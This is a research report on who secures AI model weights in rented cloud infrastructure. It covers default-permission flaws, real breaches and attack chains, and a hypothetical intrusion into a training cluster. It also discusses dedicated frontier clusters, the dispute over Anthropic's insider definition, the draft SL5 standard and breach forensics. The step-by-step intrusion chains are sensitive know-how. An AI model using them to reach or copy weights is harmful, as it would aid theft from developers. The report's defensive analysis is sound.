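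According to Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, the quick set-up for AWS's SageMaker created a role that could read and write every file in the account's S3 object storage. As soon as a SageMaker user loaded a malicious model from Hugging Face, the model could use that role, even if the user had switched off the usual option for running a model's code. Many AWS services also keep their own scripts in S3. An intruder could change those scripts and wait for a user with more permissions to run them, which in the worst case led to control of the whole account.

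AWS told Aqua that its services were "operating as expected", but said in the same reply that it had resolved the issue by changing the default roles. New SageMaker roles can access only the storage created during set-up. AWS left existing roles unchanged and e-mailed the affected customers to ask them to narrow the permissions themselves. A company that set up SageMaker before the change and missed the e-mail may still have the old role.

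### Why the defaults are so broad

Google didn't publish its reasons for the replies to XM Cyber, but there is a sensible case for granting broad access by default. The platform can't know in advance which files a customer's job will need. If it started with no access, the first job would fail, and the customer would have to work out which of many permissions was missing. Aqua found that developers of open-source tools also often grant full storage access, either to avoid breaking anything or to spare users from having to choose.

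Taking rights away later is harder still, because some customers' jobs will already depend on them. A provider that cut off storage access without notice could stop a training run that had been going for weeks. This is probably why AWS e-mailed its customers instead of changing their roles.

There is also a case for leaving the decision to the customer, who alone knows whether two teams in the same project should see each other's models. A company with one small team may be happy with a single shared boundary. Under the shared-responsibility statements of AWS, Google and Microsoft, customers are already mainly responsible for access rights.

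The weakness of this argument is that the customer did not set these rights. The provider created the account, named it and decided what it could read. By calling the result intended, the provider in effect asks the customer to find and narrow a permission that the provider chose. That is fair if the permission is visible and accurately named, but much less fair when a role called "Viewer" comes with administrator rights on a machine.

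### What a fully managed service trades

A customer of a fully managed service has fewer layers to secure, but depends more on permissions it may not be able to see or change. SageMaker's default role is in the customer's own account, where an administrator can read and edit it, but parts of Vertex AI run in projects that Google manages. When Unit 42 got into one of these projects in 2024, it could not list the rights of the account it had taken over and had to test them one by one. In Agent Engine, Unit 42 found that the credentials carried wide permissions covering services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Customers could not edit or remove these permissions, though the permissions had no effect unless the customer separately granted access to those services.

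The practical remedy is to assume that anyone who can submit a job or deploy a model can also read everything the job's service account can read. A developer would then give each job its own account where the platform allows it, and keep finished weights in a project where few people can run anything. Unit 42 similarly recommends separating test environments from live ones. Maintaining these separations takes regular work by someone who understands the cloud's permissions.

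These findings apply most directly to companies that fine-tune or deploy models on such platforms. Frontier developers seem to mostly rent bare-metal servers or managed Kubernetes for their largest training runs, though they rarely publish details. None of the researchers tested a frontier training run, and Aqua's SageMaker examples involve notebooks and deployed models, not HyperPod.

Developers that rent lower-level infrastructure can still be exposed by overly broad default permissions. Wiz got further into Hugging Face's cluster because a container could take on the identity of the server it ran on, which Wiz describes as a common weakness in the default settings of AWS's managed Kubernetes service. Aqua found that Ray, when run on ordinary AWS servers, created a role with full access to the customer's S3 storage. A developer that manages its own cluster can inspect and change both settings,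 but will probably have to do so itself.

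## Customer-side breaches through misconfiguration and stolen credentials

An attacker with a valid password, key or link doesn't need to find a flaw in the provider's platform, because the platform will release whatever the customer's settings allow. These breaches fall on the customer's side of the shared-responsibility model. In the best-documented cases, the first mistake was often small, and the damage depended on how much the attacker could then access.

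| Case | First access | What made it serious | Taken or exposed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One (2019) | Misconfigured firewall | The firewall's account could read stored files | Personal data | A regulator fined the bank |
| Microsoft's AI researchers (2023) | Storage link in public code | The link gave full control of the whole storage account | 38 TB of private files | Microsoft, as the customer |
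| Snowflake customers (2024) | Passwords stolen by malware | No second login factor | Company databases | Still in court, against Snowflake and some customers |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | A connected application's tokens | The tokens allowed bulk exports | Sales and customer records | Split between the supplier and the companies that approved its access |
| Nx package (2025) | Malicious update on a developer's computer | An automated account could create administrators | Stored files and source code | The customer had set the permissions |
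| Cryptocurrency company (2025) | Malicious file that a developer opened | A privileged container, and a password in program settings | Several million dollars | The customer had set the permissions |

### Capital One and the Snowflake customers

In 2019, an intruder copied personal data that Capital One, a US bank, kept in AWS's S3 storage. The bank had misconfigured a firewall on one of its servers, which let the intruder use the firewall to request the server's temporary credentials from AWS. AWS supplies these so that software on a server can use other services without a stored password. The firewall's account could list and copy stored files, though a firewall has little need to read them. A US banking regulator later fined Capital One, not AWS.

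Snowflake sells a cloud service for storing and analysing company databases. In 2024, a criminal group logged in to hundreds of its customers' databases with passwords that malware had stolen from computers Snowflake didn't own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the affected accounts didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, and didn't restrict logins to trusted networks, according to TechTarget. In many cases, the customer had not changed the password for up to four years.

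Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they were potentially exposed. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that data was actually stolen from at least 165, including 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster.

On a strict reading of shared responsibility, the customers should bear the loss, because they controlled the passwords and could have required a second factor. But Brian Morris, chief judge of the federal court in Montana, has let credit unions pursue negligence claims against both Snowflake and Ticketmaster, according to American Banker's *Credit unions win round against Snowflake in data breach case*. He found it plausible that both companies had a duty to protect the data with additional measures such as a second factor, and that Snowflake had failed to enforce its own standards. The ruling does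 not decide whether either company is liable.

Grande (2025) reported in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* that consumers' claims would also continue against Snowflake and two of its customers, Ticketmaster and LendingTree. That December, the US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the claims against Snowflake by one group of plaintiffs connected with the retailer Advance Auto Parts. Both sides had requested the dismissal (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025), so it probably reflects a settlement rather than a decision about fault.

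These rulings offer little comfort to an AI developer, because the plaintiffs are consumers and card issuers whose data passed through somebody else's Snowflake account. A developer that lost its own weights would be suing its own provider, under a contract that probably limits what it could recover. Snowflake responded to the thefts by planning to require a second authentication factor, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*.

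### Microsoft's 38 TB storage link

Microsoft was both the provider and the customer in the case closest to a leak from an AI project. Its researchers posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from Azure storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which grants access to anyone who has the link.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how a link that the researchers meant to share only models opened the entire storage account and let anyone change or delete the files. The link was first published in July 2020 and expired on October 5, 2021. The next day somebody extended it to 2051, presumably to avoid renewing it again. Wiz reported the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the link two days later.

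The account contained 38 TB of private data, more than the size of two full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. The data included backups of two former employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk.

Neither Wiz nor Microsoft described any unreleased models among the private files. The greater danger for an AI project may have been the permission to overwrite the public models. These were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in models that other researchers trusted. Neither company reported any sign that this had happened.

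Microsoft said that the SAS feature had no security flaw and that its researcher had created too broad a link. Wiz objected that customers can't manage these links properly. The user's browser creates the link without leaving a record in Azure, so an administrator can't list the existing links, and the storage account still appears private. Both points are fair, since the researcher chose the scope and expiry date, but administrators can't review links they don't know about. Microsoft's scanner had found this link in the public code, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

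Cancelling such a link is also disruptive, because the customer has to replace the storage account's main key, which breaks every other link signed with it. On a training cluster, that could include links that running jobs use to save checkpoints. The customer has to choose the safer options. Microsoft advises creating links that last an hour or less. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything public, and a different type of SAS token that expires within seven days and is tied to the identity of the person who created it.

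### Connected suppliers and developers' computers

Companies often connect outside software to their cloud accounts by granting it a token, which lets the software act without anyone logging in. In 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift application to copy customer data in bulk from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts sales records. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) also describes intrusions that used stolen tokens from Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce.

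A second login factor doesn't stop this kind of theft, because the token represents an approval that the customer has already given. Standard login alerts may not detect it either. The customer can watch for unusually large exports and limit what each application may read, but can't secure the supplier's copy of the token.

A stolen token can also lead attackers to systems the supplier never touched. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) links the Drift attackers to several other intrusions in which they searched companies' code repositories for more credentials and keys. Attackers who got in through a sales application could therefore reach an AI developer's storage if an employee had pasted a key into the code or a support message.

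Google Cloud describes another 2025 intrusion in which attackers went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's AWS account in under 72 hours:

1. Attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular set of tools for building software.
2. A developer's code editor installed the update, and the malicious code stole the developer's GitHub token.
3. With that token, the attackers extracted the credentials of a service account from the company's automated build system.
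4. The company had set up AWS to trust the build system, so the service account could request temporary AWS credentials.
5. Those credentials belonged to a role that could create other roles, and the attackers used it to create an administrator.

With administrator access, the attackers copied files from S3, shut down production servers, and made the company's private code public. The company detected them three days after the first compromise.

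Security guides often recommend temporary credentials because a stolen one soon stops working. The AWS credentials in this case were temporary, but the attackers controlled an account that could request them. Limiting the role's permissions would have helped more. Google Cloud recommends letting such a role update existing infrastructure but not create new roles, and the customer has to set that limit.

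Google Cloud's third case is closer to an attack on a training cluster, because the attackers moved through Kubernetes. Google attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to a North Korean group. A developer at a cryptocurrency company downloaded a file for a supposed open-source project, sent it from a personal device to a work computer and ran the code it contained. The attackers took over the work computer and probably used its open sessions to enter the company's Google Cloud account.

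They then changed Kubernetes settings so that the build system wrote account tokens into its logs. The attackers used one token with broad rights to get into a privileged container, which has nearly the same access to a server as the server's administrator. From there they reached a program that managed customer accounts and found a database password in its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. They used the password to take over several valuable accounts and withdraw the money.

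In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, credentials taken from a worker process likewise led to control of clusters with no policy rejecting privileged containers, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### How cloud intrusions begin

The 2026 figures from Google and Mandiant disagree sharply about how attackers first get in. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| First access | Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cloud cases, second half of 2025 | Mandiant's cloud cases, all of 2025 |
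|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 44.5% | 2% | 6% |
| Stolen, weak or missing credentials | 27.2% | 21% | 16% |
| Misconfiguration | 21% | 7% | – |
| Voice phishing | – | 17% | 23% |
| Email phishing | – | 12% | 15% |
| Compromised third party | – | 21% | 17% |
| Malicious insiders | – | 7% | 14% |

The first two columns come from Google Cloud's report and the third from SecurityWeek. In voice phishing, the attacker calls someone, often at a help desk, and persuades them to reset a password or approve access.

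Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the samples. Google's first set covers attacks on its own customers' systems, including automated attacks that install cryptocurrency miners on any machine with a known flaw. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), and its cloud cases include services such as Salesforce as well as rented servers. Attackers were after data in 73% of its cases from the second half of the year. Someone trying to steal model weights would probably behave more like the attackers in Mandiant's sample, though a developer with unpatched software on the internet should worry about both kinds of attack.

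Google Cloud also reports that attackers first got in through software flaws in 2.9% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because Google Cloud compares the same 2.9% with both the 44.5% and a narrower figure of 13.6%, so the 2.9% might not cover the whole category. The chart gives no incident count, but all its percentages fit a total of 81, and those for the first half of the year fit a total of 34. If those were the totals, the 2.9% was a single incident.

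Mandiant attributes 83% of its cases in the second half of the year to "identity", a category that includes insiders and malicious software updates as well as passwords and phishing. Stolen credentials in the ordinary sense account for only 21%.

Google stresses that the attacks on its customers exploited software the customers managed and didn't breach Google's own infrastructure. Google has an interest in that conclusion, so its own figures are weak evidence that its side is secure. But Mandiant's cases, which include attacks on other companies' clouds, are also mostly customer-side.

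Stolen credentials can work for years. In one of Mandiant's late 2025 cases, attackers got in with AWS access keys that had probably leaked in 2022, when intruders broke into a password-management company. As with the Snowflake passwords, replacing the keys at any time between the leak and the attack would have prevented the intrusion.

### The same chain on a training cluster

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer installs a malicious update like the one in the Nx case. The malware searches the laptop and finds a cluster access file, which holds the address of a Kubernetes cluster and often a credential for it. If the credential lasts for months, the attacker can copy the file and use it from anywhere.

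The developer can instead make researchers log in through the company's identity system with a physical security key and receive a credential that expires within hours. This requires the provider to support it and the developer to set it up. Attackers can still use malware on the laptop to act while the researcher is logged in, as they probably did at the cryptocurrency company. The developer can also accept connections only from approved company devices, which would stop an attacker from using the copied file on another machine but not from working through a compromised laptop.

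Once inside the cluster, the attacker looks through the settings of the training jobs. Researchers sometimes put a storage key there so that a job can load data and save checkpoints, and anyone allowed to view the job's settings can read the key. As on a managed platform, the remedy is to give each job a separate account that can access only the files the job needs. If the account uses temporary credentials, the job needs no stored key. Google's version for Kubernetes is called Workload Identity Federation.

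An attacker who compromises a researcher's account may not need the key, because the researcher's own access rights may be enough. Teams often let everyone read everyone else's checkpoints because researchers need to compare models and continue each other's work. One compromised account then exposes every model in the shared storage. The developer could give most researchers direct access only to small or old models and let them use the most valuable weights only through approved jobs. That would slow some research, which is probably why teams put it off.

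Broad read rights also make theft easier for employees. A Google researcher found data theft in 909 of 1,002 malicious-insider cases in US legal documents, according to Google Cloud. In 255 of those cases, the insider took data after leaving the job. The sample includes only insiders who were caught, but it shows why a developer should cancel a departing researcher's keys and links as well as the main login.

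Experiment-tracking services are outside suppliers that collect each run's settings and results so that researchers can compare them. Some also store checkpoints. Each job typically carries a token for the service, and anyone who steals it may be able to read the records of earlier runs, including any storage keys that a job uploaded by accident. Attackers who break into the supplier could get the same kinds of records from every customer, much as the Drift attackers did with sales data.

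A developer can reduce this risk by sending only measurements to the service and keeping checkpoints in its own storage. It should also use tokens that can add records but not read them, if the supplier offers them. A service that can start jobs on the cluster needs more scrutiny, because whoever controls the service may be able to run code where the weights are held.

The table shows which control breaks each link and who has to switch it on.

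| Link in the chain | Control that breaks it | Who switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious update on a laptop | Block installation scripts, or run new packages in isolation | Customer |
| Copied cluster access file | Short-lived logins from approved devices | Customer, if the provider supports them |
| Storage key in job settings | A separate account and temporary credentials for each job | Customer, using the provider's feature |
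| Broad read rights | Separate permission for valuable weights | Customer |
| Tracking-service token | Measurements only, and a token that can't read old records | Customer, if the supplier offers such tokens |
| Privileged container | A policy that rejects privileged containers | Google in GKE's Autopilot mode, customer in Standard mode |
| Copying weights out | Limits on outgoing traffic and on access to storage from outside | Customer |

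A developer that can't adopt all these controls at once should start with the limits on outgoing traffic and the separate permission for valuable weights. Each of the other controls blocks one route, but these two still help when an attacker gets in by a route nobody expected.

However, an intruder with enough rights can turn a control off. At the cryptocurrency company, the attackers changed the login-factor setting on the server that guarded the internal network, then went through it. Google Cloud recommends that high-risk changes to permissions require either a second person's approval or rights granted only for a limited time. On a training cluster, the same safeguards should also cover changes to the traffic limits and to the permissions on the weights, even for the engineers who run the cluster.

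## How the division changes for dedicated clusters built for frontier labs

The largest AI developers can rent a cluster, a building or a whole site that no other customer uses, which removes most of the risks from other tenants. The developer still has to manage its own passwords and permissions, and still depends on the companies that own and run the site.

### Who owns and runs a dedicated cluster

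Nanos and colleagues report that specialised GPU clouds have signed deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the past year. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the clouds' customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computers, and Anthropic is one of their customers. A developer could therefore sign a contract with one cloud company and run its job on a second company's servers in a third company's building.

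A dedicated cluster can take at least four forms.

| Form | Building | Servers | Daily operation | Training software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company's own site | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer, above whatever the service includes |
| A GPU cloud in leased space | Landlord | GPU cloud | GPU cloud, often with the landlord's guards | Developer |
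| A large cloud company reselling a GPU cloud's servers | GPU cloud or its landlord | GPU cloud | Both cloud companies | Developer |
| The developer's own servers in leased space | Landlord | Developer | Developer, often with the landlord's guards | Developer |

Reselling is the hardest arrangement to oversee, because the developer may have no contract with the company whose staff handle the servers. It also happens outside the large clouds. Nanos and colleagues could see, on one provider's monitoring system, the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs.

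The names of the companies in a deal don't reveal who holds the password to a server's BMC or who employs the guards. Those details belong in the contract, and both sides have good reasons to keep them private, since an attacker could use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows it to redact details about the organisations it works with from its public risk reports, as well as information it must withhold under its contracts with them.

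Anthropic has some checks that don't depend on publication. The officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. At least one outside reviewer must also see a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. That reviewer might find a weak security arrangement with a cloud provider, but outsiders would learn of it only if the reviewer could describe the weakness without disclosing confidential information.

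### The layers with only one customer

The next table covers the same layers for a developer that rents dedicated bare-metal servers. The last column lists work the developer could take over if the provider agreed.

| Layer | What disappears | What remains | What could move to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Other customers' visitors, if the developer has the whole building | Guards, technicians and the building's owner | Its own guards, cameras or approval of visitors |
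| Firmware | Reuse between customers during the rental | The BMC, the DPU and any flaws in their software | Control of the BMC and the choice of firmware versions |
| GPU network | Other tenants' servers | Whoever runs the subnet manager | The subnet manager and its keys |
| Storage | Other tenants' volumes, if the hardware is separate | Storage administrators and failed disks | The file system, and destruction of disks |
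| Control plane | Other tenants' jobs | The provider's systems for installing and monitoring servers | Job scheduling and most monitoring |
| Accounts | Very little | Stolen credentials and excessive permissions | Approval of each login by the provider's staff |

The entries under "What disappears" depend on how much the provider has reserved for the lab. It may set aside the GPU servers and the network between them but share storage, the management network or the monitoring system among all customers in the building.

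Nanos and colleagues found a serious fault in one such monitoring system. The provider's dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own data, but the key it used could read every customer's logs and measurements. The testers could see how busy other customers' GPUs were, how much data their folders held, and the names of their projects and containers. Those customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

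The testers didn't report seeing any weights this way. But a rival who saw the same measurements for a frontier developer could learn when a large training run had started and how many GPUs it used. A dedicated cluster connected to that monitoring system would have had the same problem, even with no other tenant on its servers or network.

Even if the cluster's own servers are new, a spare could bring in firmware that an earlier tenant altered, so the developer should ask for spares that no other tenant has used.

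Having a single customer also removes some of the provider's reasons for keeping control. A dedicated InfiniBand network has no other tenants to protect, so the developer could run the subnet manager, set the management keys and confirm for itself that they are in place. The provider also has less reason to withhold access to the BMC, at least until the rental ends and it has to prepare the servers for another customer.

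Taking over these jobs makes sense only for a developer with the staff to do them. A neglected subnet manager or an unpatched BMC is just as dangerous when the customer runs it. The provider may also refuse to guarantee the cluster's reliability if it can no longer change the relevant settings.

### Bare metal, zero trust and read-only access

Nanos and colleagues write that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, "insist on zero-trust policies" and generally give the operator read-only access. They interview both customers and providers, so they are in a good position to know. But they make the claim in a single sentence and don't cite a contract or name a lab, so it is better evidence of a general preference than of any particular developer's terms.

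Lambda says that frontier labs choose bare metal. This is plausible, since bare metal removes the provider's hypervisor and gives the developer control of the operating system.

"Zero trust" usually means that a system does not accept a request just because it comes from inside the network. Each person, program and machine has to prove its identity and have permission for each action. A developer that applied this to its provider would trust a connection from the provider's management network no more than one from the internet. NVIDIA's zero-trust mode for DPUs has almost the opposite purpose, since it protects the provider's DPU from the customer. A contract that mentions zero trust should therefore state which company is being protected from the other.

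Limiting the operator to read-only access on the training servers would mainly protect the run from sabotage. An operator that can read files or memory can still steal the weights, because copying a file doesn't require permission to change it. It couldn't do much harm if it could read only temperatures, error counts and network speeds.

A provider can't maintain a cluster with read-only access alone, because somebody has to restart servers, update firmware and replace broken parts. The developer can do the software work itself or give the provider's staff temporary access for each repair, as customers can at Lambda's lowest level of service.

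Limits on a login don't restrict access by other routes. A technician can remove a disk without logging in, and an administrator on the management network can use the BMC. Nanos and colleagues count it as bad design when a provider's employees can get into a customer's logs and dashboards without the customer's permission. A developer that wants to give its provider read-only access should therefore have the contract list every route into the cluster, who can use it, and who has to approve each use.

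Frontier developers can probably obtain such terms because their contracts are so large. Nanos and colleagues say that the security chiefs of new AI labs are now joining the negotiations. Anthropic helped design GKE Hypercluster, which suggests that a very large customer can influence the product as well as the contract. A university or start-up that rents 64 GPUs for a month is more likely to get the provider's standard terms.

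### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Even with a strict contract, a developer has to decide whether to guard against theft by the provider itself. Critics argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from companies like its own cloud providers and was not doing so. The dispute was about whether a provider's staff and executives count as "insiders".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version then in force, took effect on May 14, 2025. Its ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

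Anthropic's list of the attackers it had in mind included criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams", its own employees, and state programmes that don't target particular victims. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, and about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit flaws nobody else knows about. In a footnote to "internal employees", it also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

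The critics' argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Anthropic's weights, and they also have reasons to want a competitor's model.
3. With an executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. Current data-centre hardware can't keep out a skilled team with that much access.

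If all four are right, Anthropic met its promise only if the policy excluded its providers' staff. The critics thought it did not, arguing that an insider is someone who works for Anthropic, so a Google executive would be an outsider even if Google's machines held the weights. One critic estimated that a broad definition of "insider" would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers might have expected 50 to 100.

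Anthropic staff gave two main replies. One was that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to its cloud providers' environments too, without exceptions. The other was that the policy didn't cover the theft the critics described, because people at a partner company can also be insiders. On this view, what matters is who has authorised access to the weights, and most of those people work at Anthropic. Anthropic would still have to guard against a provider's employee who could touch a server but had no such authorisation, and Anthropic staff thought it was well protected against them.

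The two replies are compatible, but the second doesn't fit the footnote very well. The footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and a data-centre manager may well have that without having access to the weights themselves. The critics' reading of "insider" is also more natural, because the footnote explains the words "internal employees" and the policy deals with partners' environments separately.

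The critics' case is weaker on the exclusion of about ten highly capable groups. They said the exclusion didn't apply because a theft by a provider wouldn't require unknown software flaws. But Anthropic defined those groups by their capabilities, not by the method used in a particular theft. Google has the money and security researchers to qualify. It is less clear whether Amazon and Microsoft would too, since the exclusion covers only about ten groups worldwide.

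Defenders also replied that a provider's executives couldn't get the weights even if they tried, citing AWS Nitro and NCC Group's review of it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that a manager could walk up to a server and copy its files. It is less convincing against a team that can attach equipment to the hardware or change the software AWS installs, and it doesn't cover Google or Microsoft.

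Everyone involved seems to have considered such a theft unlikely. It would be a serious crime, and a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose many other customers. The critics answered that companies have committed large frauds before, and that Anthropic had not limited its promise to attackers with a strong motive. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether Anthropic's public commitment was accurate. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by stating which of its providers' employees the standard covered.

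### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It describes the security part of these as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The matching industry recommendation aims to prevent individuals and fairly small teams from doing catastrophic harm with stolen weights, so theft by Google or Microsoft would not be the main concern at that level.

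For AI systems that can automate AI research, Anthropic suggests much stricter security, roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels and strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers. But it makes an exception for companies and other groups bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

Under this exception, a developer following the recommendation could rent from Google, Microsoft and Amazon without having to defend its weights against them, provided they accepted such a regime. Otherwise it would have to guard against theft by its own provider. Anthropic doesn't mention cloud providers in this passage, so this is an inference from the fact that its providers include some of its main competitors.

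Under the same recommendations, even insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should not be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic refers here to "employees and contractors". A technician who works for a data-centre landlord may be neither, so it could again be unclear who counts as an insider.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to the dispute over insiders. A promise to stop every corporate espionage team was probably too ambitious for a company that depends on its competitors' data centres, but it was worded precisely enough for outsiders to test.

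### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a site would need to protect weights from the strongest attackers. SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, assumes a state-backed attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. The document is a first draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from frontier developers and data-centre companies. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

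The draft divides a developer's computers into two zones. The larger one, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the machines that need direct access to the weights, for example to train or run a model. Programs must pass testing and carry a digital signature before they run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively.

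The most unusual demand is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an intruder controls every computer inside. The idea depends on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave needs to send out.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, but a limit of about 0.5 megabits per second would stretch the theft of a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights to a year. Rounding the weights to one byte each would cut this to six months. The same connection could carry about 16,000 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token, which might be enough for a company's own researchers but not for a popular chatbot. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

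The limit makes training across several sites very difficult. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted disks. A full 14 TB checkpoint would fit on a few disks, so moving one occasionally is practical. But training at two sites normally requires exchanging updates far more often than a courier could carry them. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier as a speculative possibility for one kind of training, and list multi-site training among their main open questions.

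The building must follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, it can have windows only where safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding keeps in electromagnetic signals that an attacker might be able to use to reconstruct data. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

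Two people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels must be in the protected area at all times. Everyone else who enters, including vendors, needs a continuous escort. At least two people must also approve important operations on the weights.

The chips would have to protect the weights even from the server they are installed in. They would block the server from reading their memory, encrypt traffic between chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products fall short, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor for some of this protection and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. This supports the fourth step of the critics' argument in the dispute over Anthropic's providers.

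### Demands that a tenant could not meet alone

The draft doesn't divide these duties between a developer and the company it rents from. The table shows which of them would probably handle each duty if the developer rented dedicated bare-metal servers.

| Demand | Could the tenant meet it alone? | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Only signed and tested code in the enclave | Mostly | Provider, for any software or firmware it controls |
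| Two people to approve operations on weights | Yes, for its own staff | Provider, if its staff can reach the weights |
| Vetted staff and constant escorts | No | Provider and landlord |
| A physical limit on outgoing data | Only if it controls every connection out of the enclave | Provider |
| No outside network connections | No | Provider |
| A shielded building with controlled entrances | No | Landlord |
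| Shielded racks | No | Provider and equipment maker |
| Chips that keep out their own server | No | Chip maker |

The ban on outside connections conflicts most directly with how clouds work. Providers normally install, monitor and repair servers remotely, through a control plane that also serves other sites. At an SL5 site, the control plane would have to be inside the isolated network, and its operators would have to work in a protected area. Updates would arrive through a screening area instead of an ordinary download, so patches could take longer to reach the servers.

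Repairs would also be slower. On an ordinary cluster, one technician can replace a failed GPU. In a weight enclave, an uncleared technician would need an escort, and two cleared people would have to be present. GPUs would fail often on a cluster with thousands of them, so the provider would need to station cleared staff at the site or train the developer's staff to make repairs.

The draft builds on NIST's general catalogue of controls, which already includes instructions for organisations to state in their purchasing contracts who is responsible for security and to pass security requirements down to subcontractors. A developer that followed both instructions would have to include the landlord and the maintenance companies, even if it had no direct contract with them.

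It's less clear who should certify a rented site. In the draft, a chief security officer or site security manager replaces the government official who would normally approve the building. On a rented site, the chief security officer might work for the developer and the site security manager for the landlord, and both companies would want the site to open on time. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

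A developer has to make these arrangements before it has a model that needs them. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. But the buildings and chips take years to design, so a developer that plans to rent such a site has to agree on its requirements with the landlord before construction starts and approach the chip maker before the chip's design is final. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched its own "moonshot" research projects, which its policy describes as attempts to reach unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. Even if they succeed, Anthropic will need its providers' cooperation to use the results on rented machines.

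## What a customer can see and investigate after a breach

When a developer suspects that someone has copied its weights, it has to find out which account or machine the thief used, what left the cluster and whether the thief can still get in. If the cluster is rented, the provider holds some of the records that would help, and others exist only if someone turned on logging before the theft.

### The evidence and who holds it

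The table lists the evidence an investigator would want and which company would normally hold it under each type of service. The entries depend on who runs each layer, which a contract can change. For example, a developer that runs its own BMCs would also hold their logs.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Fully managed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity | Who logged in, from where, and which permissions changed | Customer for its servers, provider for the cloud account | Both | Mostly provider |
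| Reads of stored files | Which account read a checkpoint | Whoever runs the storage | Mostly provider | Provider |
| Network flows | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Customer for its servers, provider for the switches | Both | Mostly provider |
| Host and container events | Which programs started, and with what rights | Customer | Both | Mostly provider |
| BMC and DPU logs | Remote logins and firmware changes | Provider | Provider | Provider |
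| Memory images | Programs and keys that were never on a disk | Customer, if it makes one | Whoever can log in to the server | Provider, if anyone |

An investigator would usually need several kinds of records. If a thief uses a training job's stolen credentials to copy a checkpoint, the storage log will show the job's account reading the checkpoint, as it does at every restart. A network record might show 2 TB going to an unfamiliar address but not what the data was. Together, the two records would be strong evidence of theft.

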